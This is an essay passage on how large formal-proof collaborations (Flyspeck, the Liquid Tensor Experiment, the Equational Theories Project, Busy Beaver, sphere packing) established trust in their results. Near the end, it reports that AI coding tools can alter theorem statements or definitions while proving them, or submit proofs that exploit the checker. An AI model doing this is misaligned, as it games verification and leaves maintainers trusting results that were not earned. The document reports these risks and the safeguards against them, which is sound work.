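Dividing the project between two proof assistants let specialists work in the system they knew, but neither system's kernel could check the translation between the two. Hales reported later experiments towards redoing the graph list in HOL Light, which might take 3,000 hours of computing. The experiments had produced a second, partly manual translation, and someone still needed to check that it agreed with the first.

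### Auditing the formal proof

Once the proof assistants had replaced the referees, Mark Adams asked who should check the result. He recommended that an auditor assume malicious intent and ignore the team's reputation. A contributor might exploit a flaw in the software to collect a bounty, or a manager might do so to finish on time. Lean's manual now advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the same suspicion.

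To show the danger was real, Adams changed one of Flyspeck's lemmas into a false statement and got HOL Light to accept it. Proof files in HOL Light are ordinary programs, and a program can sometimes get around the kernel. Adams printed the altered code in his paper and challenged readers to find the trick. A person reading files of several thousand lines would probably miss it.

Adams's method therefore audits a replay of the proof instead of the proof files. An adapted version of HOL Light records every basic logical step as the proof runs, and a simpler program replays only those steps. The auditor then examines the resulting axioms, the final theorem and the definitions it uses. This method would have exposed the planted lemma, because the recording version of HOL Light rejects it. Adams replayed the text part, about 1.3 billion steps, in two programs. HOL Zero, which he considered the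 most trustworthy system of its kind, took about six hours, and a stripped-down HOL Light took a little over 30 minutes. Both produced the same final theorem, and neither showed any added axioms.

Adams then compared the conjecture with the formal statement, which is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. Dividing the number of centres by r³ gives the density of the packing inside the sphere. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18, about 0.74, plus an error c/r that shrinks to zero as the sphere grows. The team had avoided mentioning volume so that a reader would have fewer definitions to check. They had also proved a list of basic facts about the remaining definitions, for example that squaring the square root of a non-negative number gives that number.

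The audit was partial. Adams examined the definition of a packing but did not follow every definition beneath it. He left out the graph list, the linear programs and the nonlinear inequalities, so the audit did not cover the hand translation. He also says that it was not independent, since he had worked on Flyspeck, and the 2014 announcement lists him as a project manager. Other people have rerun the proof. Hales reports that the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee each checked all the parts. Rerunning the files shows that they still compile, which is less than Adams was asking for. He estimated that a full audit would first need substantial work on the Isabelle part, and then perhaps a month of computing.

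### Why Scholze wanted a machine to check him

Scholze and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces, the usual setting for ideas like continuity, with objects that behave better in algebra. The theorem would let them treat much of analysis over the real numbers in this way. It says that certain groups, written Ext, are all zero.

Ext measures the ways of building a larger object out of two smaller ones. For example, two groups with two elements each can be combined into a group with four elements either side by side or as the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 with addition modulo 4. The first Ext group for this pair has two elements, one for each way. If it were zero, only the side-by-side combination would exist. According to the theorem, Ext is zero when the two objects are a space of measures and a p-Banach space, both of which come from analysis.

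Scholze gives his reasons in *Liquid tensor experiment*. So much depended on the theorem, he writes, that "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019, "almost getting crazy over it". Study groups around the world were reading his lecture notes on condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake could go unnoticed.

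Scholze also worried that he could persuade people of a wrong proof. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution. Later, some top mathematicians accepted his proof of an important conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up. Asking another expert to look at the argument was therefore a weak test for someone with his reputation.

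The difficulty in the Liquid Tensor Experiment was keeping track of sizes through a long algebraic construction and choosing constants in exactly the right order, rather than the length of the proof. Most of the argument uses undergraduate mathematics. The central statement has the form "for every … there is … such that for every … there is …", with six such steps, and swapping two of them would break it. Scholze later said that he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof, whereas a proof assistant keeps track of all of them at every step.

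Scholze's reputation also mattered. Johan Commelin, who later led the project with Adam Topaz, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he had feared spending two years on the proof only to hear that everyone already believed it because Scholze had proved it. Commelin asked Scholze to say publicly that the work was important, and Scholze's challenge appeared on Kevin Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020.

### Statements first, proofs later

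About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) describes how they worked. They picked a target, such as a theorem or a construction, and wrote a specification of the properties that the rest of the project would need from it. Then they broke the target into simpler parts and treated each part the same way. They could postpone definitions as well as proofs, so the method goes a little further than dividing a proof into lemmas.

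For months, the final theorem stood in Lean with "sorry" in place of its proof, while the machinery needed to make sense of Ext was still incomplete. The Lean community's progress report, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, lists who was building what. Scott Morrison had contributed the definition of Ext to Mathlib. Topaz had proved that condensed abelian groups form the right kind of category for it, Filippo Nuccio was working on spaces of measures, and Andrew Yang was developing tools for computing Ext. Even the theorem's statement depended on an assumption that nobody had formalized, until the team proved one last fact about condensed abelian groups.

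Informal papers also postpone proofs, but their readers have to check that the argument is not circular, which Lean does automatically. Mathematicians often write that something follows "by the proof of" a lemma, because the proof establishes more than the lemma states. This is impossible in Lean, which retains only the fact that a checked proof is valid. Anyone who needs the extra information has to put it in a separate statement. Commelin and Topaz consider this an advantage because it enforces what Tao called decoupling.

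The method also simplified the proof. Scholze and Clausen had used a Breen–Deligne resolution, whose existence depends on results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team found that the proof needed only two of the resolution's properties, and that a simpler construction, due to MacLane, had both. To make the substitution, they needed one lemma that they could not find in the literature.

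### The doubtful part

The team started with the part that worried Scholze. If that part had failed, the work on Ext and spaces of measures would have lost most of its purpose. They finished it about six months after the challenge and announced the result in June 2021.

In a progress report that month, Scholze wrote that the experiment had verified everything he had been unsure about. The group had followed his lecture notes closely and worked through one lemma after another, although he had expected them to begin by digesting the whole proof into a detailed plan. When they could not see how to continue even on paper, they asked in a discussion thread that he took part in, and they usually settled the question quickly. They often added a lemma to the blueprint only after completing its Lean proof, so in this half of the project the blueprint was partly a record of finished work.

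The notes were correct apart from small imprecisions, though Scholze admitted that one of these had made him sweat. It concerned the size of an element in a quotient, where many different elements count as the same one. The argument assumed that one of those elements has the smallest size, but their sizes may only approach a limit, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach 0 without reaching it. One lemma also had a hypothesis that needed correcting. Both repairs were minor, but Scholze said these were the kinds of oversight he had worried about, since the proof left little room for constants to change.

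The second half, which connected the verified part to the theorem in the challenge, took another year. Its mathematics was less in doubt. The last proof went through on 14 July 2022, and Commelin (2022) drafted the announcement the next day.

### Testing definitions with examples

Lean had accepted the proof, but the theorem was that certain Ext groups are zero, and a wrong definition could easily make that true. *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, from the Lean community, points out that the team could have defined Ext to be always 0, or accidentally made every condensed abelian group trivial. Commelin had raised the same concern in a 2022 talk, which *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) discusses. A project may contain thousands of definitions, and people have to infer what the proof is about from how those definitions behave.

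After completing the proof, the team wrote a folder of examples for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. Each file takes a definition used in the final statement and proves facts about it that these readers would expect.

Some of these facts determine the object completely. The file on real numbers proves that Lean's reals form an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. It then proves that any other field with these properties has the same structure as Lean's reals. A reader who accepts this does not need to know how Lean constructs the real numbers. The file on profinite sets shows that every profinite set in Lean has the three properties in the textbook definition, and that anything with those properties gives a profinite set in Lean. For spaces of measures, the examples connect the project's construction to a more familiar description.

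Other examples only rule out particular mistakes. The four-element groups from earlier would expose a definition that made Ext zero everywhere, because Ext should have two elements in that case. A definition could still pass that test and be wrong in another case. The authors claim only that a reader can go through the examples, look at the short final statement and be "reasonably confident". The same people wrote the definitions and the tests, so a shared misunderstanding could have affected both. Even so, checking the statement no longer required someone who could read the project's code in depth. Any mathematician who knew the subject could suggest another example to check in Lean.

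### An expert on call

A proof assistant can show exactly where the proof of a lemma fails, but not whether the lemma is false, needs another hypothesis or has a longer proof than anyone expected. Scholze could often tell, because he knew why each step was there and how much the constants could change before the argument broke. Without him, the formalizers would have had to reconstruct much of that knowledge. They might also have been tempted to weaken the lemma until they could prove it, and hope that the rest of the argument would still work.

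Hales did the same job for Flyspeck, along with most of the other jobs. For more than eleven years, he divided up the text part, assigned its lemmas, reran the submissions and rewrote the mathematics. This meant he could see that Marchal's idea was worth starting again for, but the project depended heavily on one person's time. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Commelin and Topaz took over most of this work, so Scholze mainly dealt with steps where others were already stuck. The experiment took 19 months, but the difference in duration is not a fair measure of the two methods, because Flyspeck included enormous calculations and had to develop much of its own library, whereas the later team could start from Mathlib.

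Hales and colleagues estimate that only a small part of auditing a completed formal proof needs specialized mathematical knowledge, mainly to check that the final statement matches the intended theorem. Any trained user of the two proof assistants could do the rest.

The kernel also limited how much anyone had to trust the experts. Scholze had persuaded good mathematicians with wrong arguments before, and he could have done so again in the discussion thread. But whenever he explained how to fill a gap, somebody had to turn the explanation into a proof that Lean accepted. The kernel could not check his judgement about what the definitions ought to mean.

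## The Equational Theories Project and the fifth Busy Beaver number: accepting work from strangers

Hales could rerun every file contributors sent him for the Kepler proof because only about ten people had lemmas accepted. In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to answer 22 million questions. It had more than fifty contributors, who mostly did not know one another well. The organizers could not vouch for that much work, so they accepted a proof only if it passed an automatic check in Lean. Earlier that year another online collaboration had determined the fifth Busy Beaver number, with a final proof from a contributor known only as mxdys.

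### Twenty-two million small questions

A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The whole numbers with addition are one example. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x or the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use ◇ at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project's participants asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. The participants had answered all of them by 14 April 2025, according to their own report, *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025).

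A "yes" needs a proof. For example, the law x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because y can be anything, including x. A "no" needs a magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second, and this can be a very small table. The logical operation NAND ("not both") gives 0 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so the operation is commutative. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, whereas 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1, so it is not associative. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law. The same table refutes many other implications, because no law that holds in it can imply a law that fails in it. Participants searched every table with up to four elements and found that 524 of them were enough to refute more than 96% of the false implications.

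There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, which is too many to search, so contributors looked for larger tables that follow a formula. One example involves the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y). Apart from the one-element table, which obeys every law, no table with fewer than seven elements obeys it. An 11-element table does. Its elements are the remainders 0 to 10 on division by 11, and x ◇ y is the remainder of x + 7y. Then (x ◇ y) ◇ x is 8x + 7y, and combining this with y gives 8x + 14y. Combining y with that gives 56x + 99y, which leaves the same remainder as x because 55 and 99 are multiples of 11, so the law holds. But x ◇ x is 8x, so the table breaks the law x = x ◇ x, and the first law does not imply the second.

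Many answers follow from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The same reasoning extends refutations. Commutativity implies the law x ◇ (y ◇ y) = (y ◇ y) ◇ x, but the NAND table shows that commutativity doesn't imply associativity, so this law doesn't imply it either. Answers also carry over when the order of every product is reversed, a symmetry called duality. Duality turns x = x ◇ y into x = y ◇ x and leaves x = x ◇ x unchanged, so the proof above also shows that x = y ◇ x implies x = x ◇ x.

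With these rules, 10,657 direct proofs were enough to establish all 8,178,279 true implications, including each law's implication of itself. The nearly 13.9 million false implications followed from 586,925 refutations in Lean. Most of those refutations came in groups, each established by a single table.

### From a list on a forum to an automatic queue

The method came from the 2023 formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Contributors to that project claimed tasks from Tao's lists on the Lean forum, first come, first served. They could then take their time without worrying that someone else would finish the task first, and they could hand it back if they got stuck. The project took three weeks. In the first few days, the participants had to settle how to express Shannon entropy in Lean, because most of the later work depended on it. The system of claiming tasks worked, but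 Bolan and colleagues note that organizers spent a lot of time updating the lists by hand.

*Proposing a universal algebra exploration using Lean* (Tao, 2024) announced the new project with a repository containing a few proofs about 11 test laws. By day 3, updating the task list had become "extraordinarily time-consuming" (Tao, 2024, *Thoughts and impressions thread*), and the organizers had moved to a task board on GitHub. An organizer posted a task there, a contributor claimed it with a comment, and a script made sure that only one person held each task. When the contributor submitted code, a server built the whole project, replayed the proofs through Lean's kernel, and ran lean4lean, a separately written checker. An organizer then reviewed and merged the code, which marked the task as complete.

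Shreyas Srinivas, who had suggested the board, observed on the first day that people who worked more slowly found most tasks already taken, which favoured "a certain competitive mindset geared for speed". Tao hoped that harder tasks would suit people who preferred to think for longer.

Much of the work did not need a task. On 27 September Nicholas Carlini posted on the forum that a program had generated 19,000 short Lean proofs, and asked whether this duplicated anyone else's work. About 80 minutes later there were 54,000. By day 4 Tao no longer knew everything that was going on. Polymath1 could hardly have worked this way, because it relied on Gowers and Tao to sort its comments.

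The project also used its blueprint differently from the usual large formalization. Tao (2025), in slides also titled *The Equational Theories Project*, describes the usual recipe as a GitHub repository plus a blueprint. Planning with a blueprint requires a known proof, and for most of the 22 million questions nobody had one, so participants used the blueprint to record techniques after finding them. For individual hard cases they still used it as a plan, revising it several times alongside the Lean code.

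### "Conjectured" and "proven"

At first people tracked progress with a hand-drawn diagram that had an arrow for each known implication. Bhavik Mehta pointed out on the first day that a missing arrow could mean either that the implication was false or that nobody knew whether it was true.

The organizers soon gave every question an explicit status. *Equational theories project*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, calls an answer "proven" if Lean has verified it and "conjectured" if a person or computer has claimed it but Lean hasn't verified it. A question normally went from unknown to conjecture to theorem, according to *Equational Theories Project*, a talk by two participants (Weber and Tsyrklevich, 2025). A contributor with a proof on paper could record it at once under a special keyword in the Lean files, and others could work on formalizing it.

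A public dashboard displayed the totals. Programs updated them from the Lean files after every change to the code, whereas Polymath8's table of records relied on people remembering to change a mark. Another web page let anyone paste in an operation table and see which laws it obeyed. If the table settled an open question, the page displayed instructions for submitting it. People could therefore test and use a counterexample before anyone had formalized it.

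The distinction mattered most near the end. Lean had verified all the true implications by 4 October, day 9 of the project, and participants had informal refutations of all the false ones by 21 November. Three of these refutations still had no formal version in January 2025, and participants did not formalize the last one until April. For almost five months, whether the project was finished depended on whether informal proofs counted.

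### People, provers and language models

Automated theorem provers found most of the difficult positive proofs. Unlike a proof assistant, an automated prover searches for proofs on its own, usually in a narrower kind of logic. One of them, Vampire, could prove every true implication in the main project. Tao calls such software "good old fashioned AI" in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. Automated provers can produce wrong results, so participants wrote scripts that converted their output into Lean proofs.

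Large language models did much less. Participants used them to write code for the web pages and to complete lines of Lean. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a particular law. Participants then verified the rules formally, which settled every implication from that law. On the hard cases, the models offered nothing useful beyond what people had already thought of. These were the public models of 2024, so their performance is weak evidence of what current models could do.

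A small neural network trained on 60% of the known answers predicted answers it had not seen with 99.7% accuracy. Trained on only 0.1% of the answers, it was still right 92.2% of the time. But an error rate of 0.3% would mean about 66,000 wrong answers across the whole project, and nothing marks which ones are wrong. Such predictions can help people decide what to try first, but they cannot replace the proofs.

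People mattered most for the last few refutations. About two dozen each needed a delicate construction made for that case alone. The hardest, which showed that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)), took several months to find and formalize. Several contributors wrote its Lean proof, which has just over 4,000 lines. The participants also repeated the exercise for finite magmas only, where one question (and its mirror image under duality) was still open when they published their report.

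### Which errors Lean caught

Bolan and colleagues write that many of the informal proofs contained non-trivial errors. Lean kept these errors out of the "proven" column, because an argument with a gap does not compile. The check worked equally well whether a proof came from a professor, a student or a badly written script, and it let people submit ideas they were unsure of without putting the result at risk.

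Other errors occurred before anything reached Lean. Several false proofs of the remaining finite question came from a mistake in how people wrote its assumptions for Prover9, another automated prover. A useful fact about finite magmas is that multiplying on the right by a fixed element never merges two elements if and only if it reaches every element. In Prover9, a variable without an explicit "for all" gets one that covers the whole formula, including both sides of the "if and only if". If someone leaves out the "for all" on each side, the formula requires the equivalence separately for every choice of elements, instead of comparing two general properties. When the two elements being compared are the same, "never merges" is trivially true, so the formula implies that, in every magma, multiplying on the right by any fixed element reaches every element. That is false, and a prover that assumes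 it can derive conclusions that don't follow.

This is a statement error in the input to another program. Lean would have rejected the argument once somebody tried to translate it, but until then it could mislead everyone working on the problem.

Lean also could not catch bookkeeping mistakes. Renumbering eleven laws at the start produced a lot of typos, and Tao was glad to have fixed the numbering before the list grew to thousands. On day 7 he recorded that participants had at one point thought they had proved or conjectured 99.958% of the answers, but this figure seems to have been wrong. It included conjectures, so Lean had not checked everything behind it. Bolan and colleagues warn that a simple indexing error in a script could fill the project with false conjectures and waste contributors' time. The scripts that ran the automatic checks were not formally verified either, so testing and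 user reports were the only ways to find faults in them.

Lean also doesn't check whether work is worth doing. The organizers wrote their own theory of free magmas (magmas that obey only the laws every magma obeys) before they noticed that Mathlib already had one, and by then it was not worth changing the code. Participants developed an elaborate theory for one law, and small finite counterexamples later made it unnecessary. They were still rather glad to have the theory, because they would not have found it if the counterexamples had come first.

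Bolan and colleagues attribute the project's success partly to features of the problem. The goal was precise, and people could count what remained. The questions ranged from trivial to very hard, so a method that failed on one could still succeed on thousands of others. Contributors also needed little advanced mathematics and no knowledge of one another's work. Few research problems have all these features. Their administrative advice carries over more easily. They recommend appointing a team of maintainers before inviting contributors, instead of assembling one once work is already coming in.

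### The fifth Busy Beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a head that reads one cell at a time on an endless tape of 0s and 1s, and it is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, the machine either has an instruction, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or has no instruction and halts. The fifth Busy Beaver number, S(5), is the largest number of steps that any five-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of all 0s, excluding machines that never halt.

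In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the record meant showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will run forever. No general method can decide whether any given Turing machine will run forever.

Such claims were hard to check in earlier work. Allen Brady's 1983 proof that S(4) = 107 relied on his examining printouts of the last few machines until he had established "to the author's satisfaction" that they never halt. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal and claimed that the program settled all but 43 five-state machines. His claims were largely right, but nobody could easily confirm them.

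In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration open to anyone. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Most contributors had no academic position, and some never gave their real names. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which takes a machine and reports that it halts, that it never halts, or that the decider could not determine which.

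Most deciders look for a set of situations that the machine can never leave. Suppose a machine in state A reads 0, writes 1, moves right and enters state B, and in state B it does the same but returns to A. It has no instructions for reading 1, so it would halt if it read one. At the start, the head is on a 0 and every cell to its right is also 0. This stays true after every step, so the machine never reads a 1 and never halts. For more complicated machines, the decider has to find such a set itself, then confirm that the set contains the starting situation, that no step leads out of it and that the machine does not halt anywhere in it.

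### Two programs and a written proof

The collaboration accepted a decider only after somebody else had written an independent version that gave matching results and someone had written a proof that the method was correct. Contributors worked in whatever programming language they liked, including C++, Rust, Haskell and Python, and shared more than twenty collections of code.

The two conditions covered different faults. If one programmer made a slip, the second program would probably disagree with the first about some machine. If the method was wrong, two programs that implemented it correctly could give the same wrong answers, and only the written proof would help catch the error. Blanchard and colleagues do not list the bugs that these comparisons exposed, so it is hard to say how much the rule achieved in practice.

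All the deciders also started from the same list of 88,664,064 unsolved machines, which the organizers had generated in 2022. If that list had omitted a machine, every decider would have missed it, no matter how many people had rewritten the code. The same weakness appeared on a small scale in Polymath8, when two people confirmed a number by separate calculations that turned out to have a part in common.

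### The proof by mxdys

Some contributors began formally verifying deciders as early as 2022, without being asked. Maja Kądziołka formalized several in Rocq and, with Jason Yuen, proved that 12 especially difficult machines never halt. Most participants thought Rocq would be too slow to generate the full list of machines, so they expected any formal proof to rely on an outside list.

In spring 2024 mxdys released a Rocq proof that did generate the list. The first version left 82 machines unsolved, the second left one, and the third left none. The proof incorporated most of the group's work from the previous two years, along with new deciders by mxdys. The main proof has 27,274 lines, and another 10,553 lines come mostly from Kądziołka's project.

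There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the instructions of a five-state machine, but the proof considers only 181,385,789 machines. It starts with a machine that has no instructions and adds one only when the machine needs it to continue. For example, suppose the first instruction makes the machine write 0, move right and stay in state A. The machine will keep moving right over 0s forever and never use its other nine instructions. The proof can therefore treat all 21⁹ ways to fill those in, about 794 billion machines, as a single case.

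Programs inside the proof deal with each remaining machine. A decider for loops settles about 175.4 million, and another decider settles 6.0 million more. Only 6,837 need other methods, and 13 of these needed individual proofs. One of the 13 repeats a pattern forever, but only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. The last to be solved, Skelet #17, was one of the machines Georgiev left unsolved in 2003. The complete check originally took about 13 hours on a laptop, and later improvements reduced it to about 45 minutes.

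The proof made the 2022 list and the rule about independent programs obsolete for S(5). People could accept that S(5) = 47,176,870 without knowing who mxdys was or understanding the new deciders.

### What people still had to trust

They did need to know what Rocq had proved. The final statement and the definitions behind it are in a separate, commented file of 121 lines, which Blanchard and colleagues say can be read without expertise in Rocq. The proof also prints the one axiom it uses, a widely accepted principle that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. A dishonest contributor could still have exploited a bug in Rocq. To rule this out, two experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, joined the team and reviewed the proof. Readers who cannot repeat that review have to trust them, so reputation still mattered, but for a much smaller question than whether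 181 million machines had been classified correctly.

Results outside the formal proof still needed the older kind of check, independent recalculation. From the list of machines that the proof had produced, the group calculated that a halting five-state machine can leave at most 4,098 1s on its tape. Rocq had not checked that calculation, so they asked others to repeat it independently, and three got the same answer.

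The Equational Theories Project leaves a larger step outside its proof assistant. Lean checked the direct proofs and refutations, but ordinary programs apply transitivity and duality to get the other answers. These rules are simple and anyone can rerun the programs, but a reader who looks up one of the 22 million answers may be relying on code that Lean has not checked. Bolan and colleagues say that a single Lean theorem covering the whole project is possible in principle.

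The project had the advantage that each statement says only that one numbered law does or does not imply another, with the laws taken from a shared list. A contributor could not quietly prove something weaker without changing that list, and maintainers would see the change in review. Soon after reading Tao's announcement, a volunteer, Amir Livne Bar-on, wrote the script that generated the list. Participants later derived a formula for the number of laws of each size, which also gives 4,694. This match is some evidence that the list is complete, though it would not reveal a law with a misplaced bracket.

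Maintainers also had to watch for shortcuts. They banned a Lean command that trusts the compiler instead of having the kernel check the result, and they used a replay tool to confirm that every proof relied only on permitted axioms. Bolan and colleagues describe this as a precaution against proofs that exploit the system, which an AI tool might contribute. They also note that some AI coding tools can edit a theorem's statement or definitions while working on its proof, and that checking the proof will not catch such changes.

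So contributors did not need to trust one another's proofs, but they all had to trust the maintainers, who reviewed code and definitions, repaired the automatic checks, set tasks and helped anyone who was stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare the job to that of a principal investigator or senior researcher in a large experiment, because it requires understanding the whole project as well as its software. They attribute some of the project's poor design choices to the shortage of maintainers at the beginning.

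## Sphere packing and Tau Ceti: AI contributions inside projects directed by people

By late 2025, AI companies were among the strangers offering proofs to formalization projects. One project was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's theorem about packing balls in eight dimensions, part of the work that won her a Fields Medal in 2022. Math, Inc. finished the proof in five days without telling the project's leaders. Lean accepted the proof, but the project later threw the code away. In another project, Tau Ceti, AI writes all the mathematics, and people decide what it should work on and how other AIs should judge the results.

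### A project with its own plan

The densest sphere packing in eight dimensions, E₈, fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. To prove that no packing is denser, Viazovska used a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It requires a smooth function f that is not zero everywhere and is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin. Its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, must never be negative. The density of any packing is then at most f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius ½. Viazovska found a function for which this limit is exactly the density of E₈.

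Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on an exchange in Lausanne, began formalizing Viazovska's sphere packing proof with her in early 2024, hoping to learn it from her. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint herself, and Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta joined later. They replaced one part of her argument with a more algebraic proof by Lee, which looked easier to formalize. The maintainers describe this history in a blog post for the Sphere Packing Project.

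The team also wrote the definitions. In their code, a packing is a set of centres that are all at least some positive distance apart, and the main theorem is a single equation setting the highest possible density in dimension 8 equal to the density of E₈ (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). These definitions and the theorem statement later made Math, Inc.'s work much easier to check.

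In June 2025 the team opened the project to the public. The contribution rules in its code repository, Sphere Packing in Lean, require every pull request (a proposed change to the code) to pass automatic checks and get a reviewer's approval. The team also welcomed AI-written pull requests and revised them where necessary. That autumn Math, Inc. reported that its agent, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps, including a version of a contour integral that the team had struggled with for months. The company submitted some of these results and then stopped communicating.

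### What Math, Inc. delivered

On 30 January 2026 Jesse Han, the company's chief executive, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and asked for help with the 24-dimensional version of the theorem. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

Neither side's account mentions an earlier agreement about who would finish the proof. The team had publicly invited AI companies to take part, most recently at a workshop in December, but expected more pull requests like the ones it was already reviewing. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026), who is Hariharan's PhD adviser, criticises Math, Inc., writing that it chose to work in secret for "a splashy result" and repeating another mathematician's name for this, "drive-by proving". The team feared that the company would take credit for almost two years of planning by mostly early-career researchers,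 but worried more that it would declare the project finished, which would remove the incentive to improve the code.

Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. gives a different explanation in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. He says the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It then used the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when Gauss produced a complete formalization. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, adding that the company would be more careful in future. Hariharan said that his team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work.

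Poiroux's account is plausible, and nothing in the team's history contradicts it. But even if the company didn't mean to hide anything, it could have sent an email before starting the test.

The two groups then agreed to announce the result jointly and to work openly on improving the code, and the company agreed to credit the team. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) credits the team's blueprint and codebase. It also reports the team's estimate that dimension 8 would have taken six more months with existing tools. In the abstract for the talk *Scaling up autoformalization*, Lichtman (2026) writes that Gauss "assisted" the team.

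Before the announcement, the team checked that Gauss had not changed any definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They looked briefly for code that might trick the system, and David Renshaw of Avigad's institute ran a tool that rechecks finished proofs. They could do all this without following the new proofs, because people had already written the definitions and the final statement.

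Gauss expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a clean-up pass reduced it to 60,000. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional theorem in two weeks, with the original paper as its only input, though it could build on the eight-dimensional work. The whole formalization came to about 200,000 lines, down from a peak of 500,000.

### What happened to the code

In April, Hariharan and his co-authors, who included Poiroux, were still bringing the code for dimension 8 up to standard. They remarked that generating the proof had been easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. By October the team had given up on the cleanup. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report that it was more trouble than it was worth, and that the team found it better to throw the code away and "do it right", still with a lot of help from AI.

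That essay also accuses Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project, and says that the company demonstrated its technology but otherwise "contributed nothing to mathematics". This is harsher than Avigad's assessment in March, when he called the community cautiously optimistic about the collaboration, and it seems too harsh. Gauss showed that the team's definitions and blueprint could support a complete proof, and it filled gaps that had held people up. The decision to discard the code is stronger evidence against the code's usefulness, because the team had spent months trying to use it and had the AI tools and motivation to do so.

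### What a correct proof can lack

The kernel had accepted all the code that the team threw away. The problem, according to Hariharan and colleagues, was that Gauss had introduced many small definitions with little or no API (the basic lemmas that let other people use a definition without looking inside it). For example, someone who defines the density of a packing should also prove that enlarging the whole packing leaves the density unchanged. Otherwise everyone who needs that fact has to prove it again from the definition.

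Gauss also proved things that were too narrow to reuse, including special cases of results already in Mathlib. Some of these were about the Fourier transform of a Gaussian, or bell curve. In general, for any positive number a, the transform of e^(−πax²) is e^(−πy²/a) divided by √a. A proof for only a = 2 would be correct, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a = 3. However, Gauss also proved a result about modular forms, the functions central to Viazovska's construction, that was more general than the theorem needed.

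Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Long proofs take longer to compile and are harder to maintain. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and somebody has to repair any proof that stops working.

Nobody fully understood the code either. In April the team was still investigating how closely it followed the proof in the blueprint. A reader could be certain that the theorem was true and still not know which argument the code used. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so certainty alone was of little use to the team, who had started the project to understand the proof better and to build a library for future work. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, has since distinguished verifying a theorem from "canonising" it, using sphere packing as the example.

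### How Mathlib asks for more

Mathlib's reviewers look for these missing qualities before they accept a contribution. They may ask for more work on a correct proof because its theorem should be more general, its definition duplicates an existing one, or other users would struggle to find it. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) summarizes ten values that the October essay derives from Mathlib's own. They include reviewing additions publicly, avoiding duplication, generalizing theorems, linking to the existing literature, staying compatible with every new version of Lean, and not accepting bad code with a plan to "fix it later".

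This takes a lot of expert time. Topaz (2024), in *What formalized mathematics is all about*, counted about 30 maintainers and 50 reviewers for over 300 contributors. By October 2025 the library had grown to over 500 contributors and 1.9 million lines, according to the Mathlib Initiative, a programme set up that September to support it. A few months later, Commelin (2026), in *The Mathlib Initiative*, listed review times among the main difficulties that came with this growth.

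AI widens the gap between how fast proofs are written and how fast they are reviewed. In five days Gauss added 60,000 lines to the sphere-packing project, equal to about 3% of what people had put into Mathlib since 2017. The project had looser standards than Mathlib, but its maintainers still could not merge AI-assisted work as fast as it arrived. Cameron Freer, who developed Lean skills for the AI model Claude, submitted 36 pull requests in a few weeks, and the maintainers had merged 16 of them by the time they wrote their history of the project.

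### Tau Ceti: people write the plan

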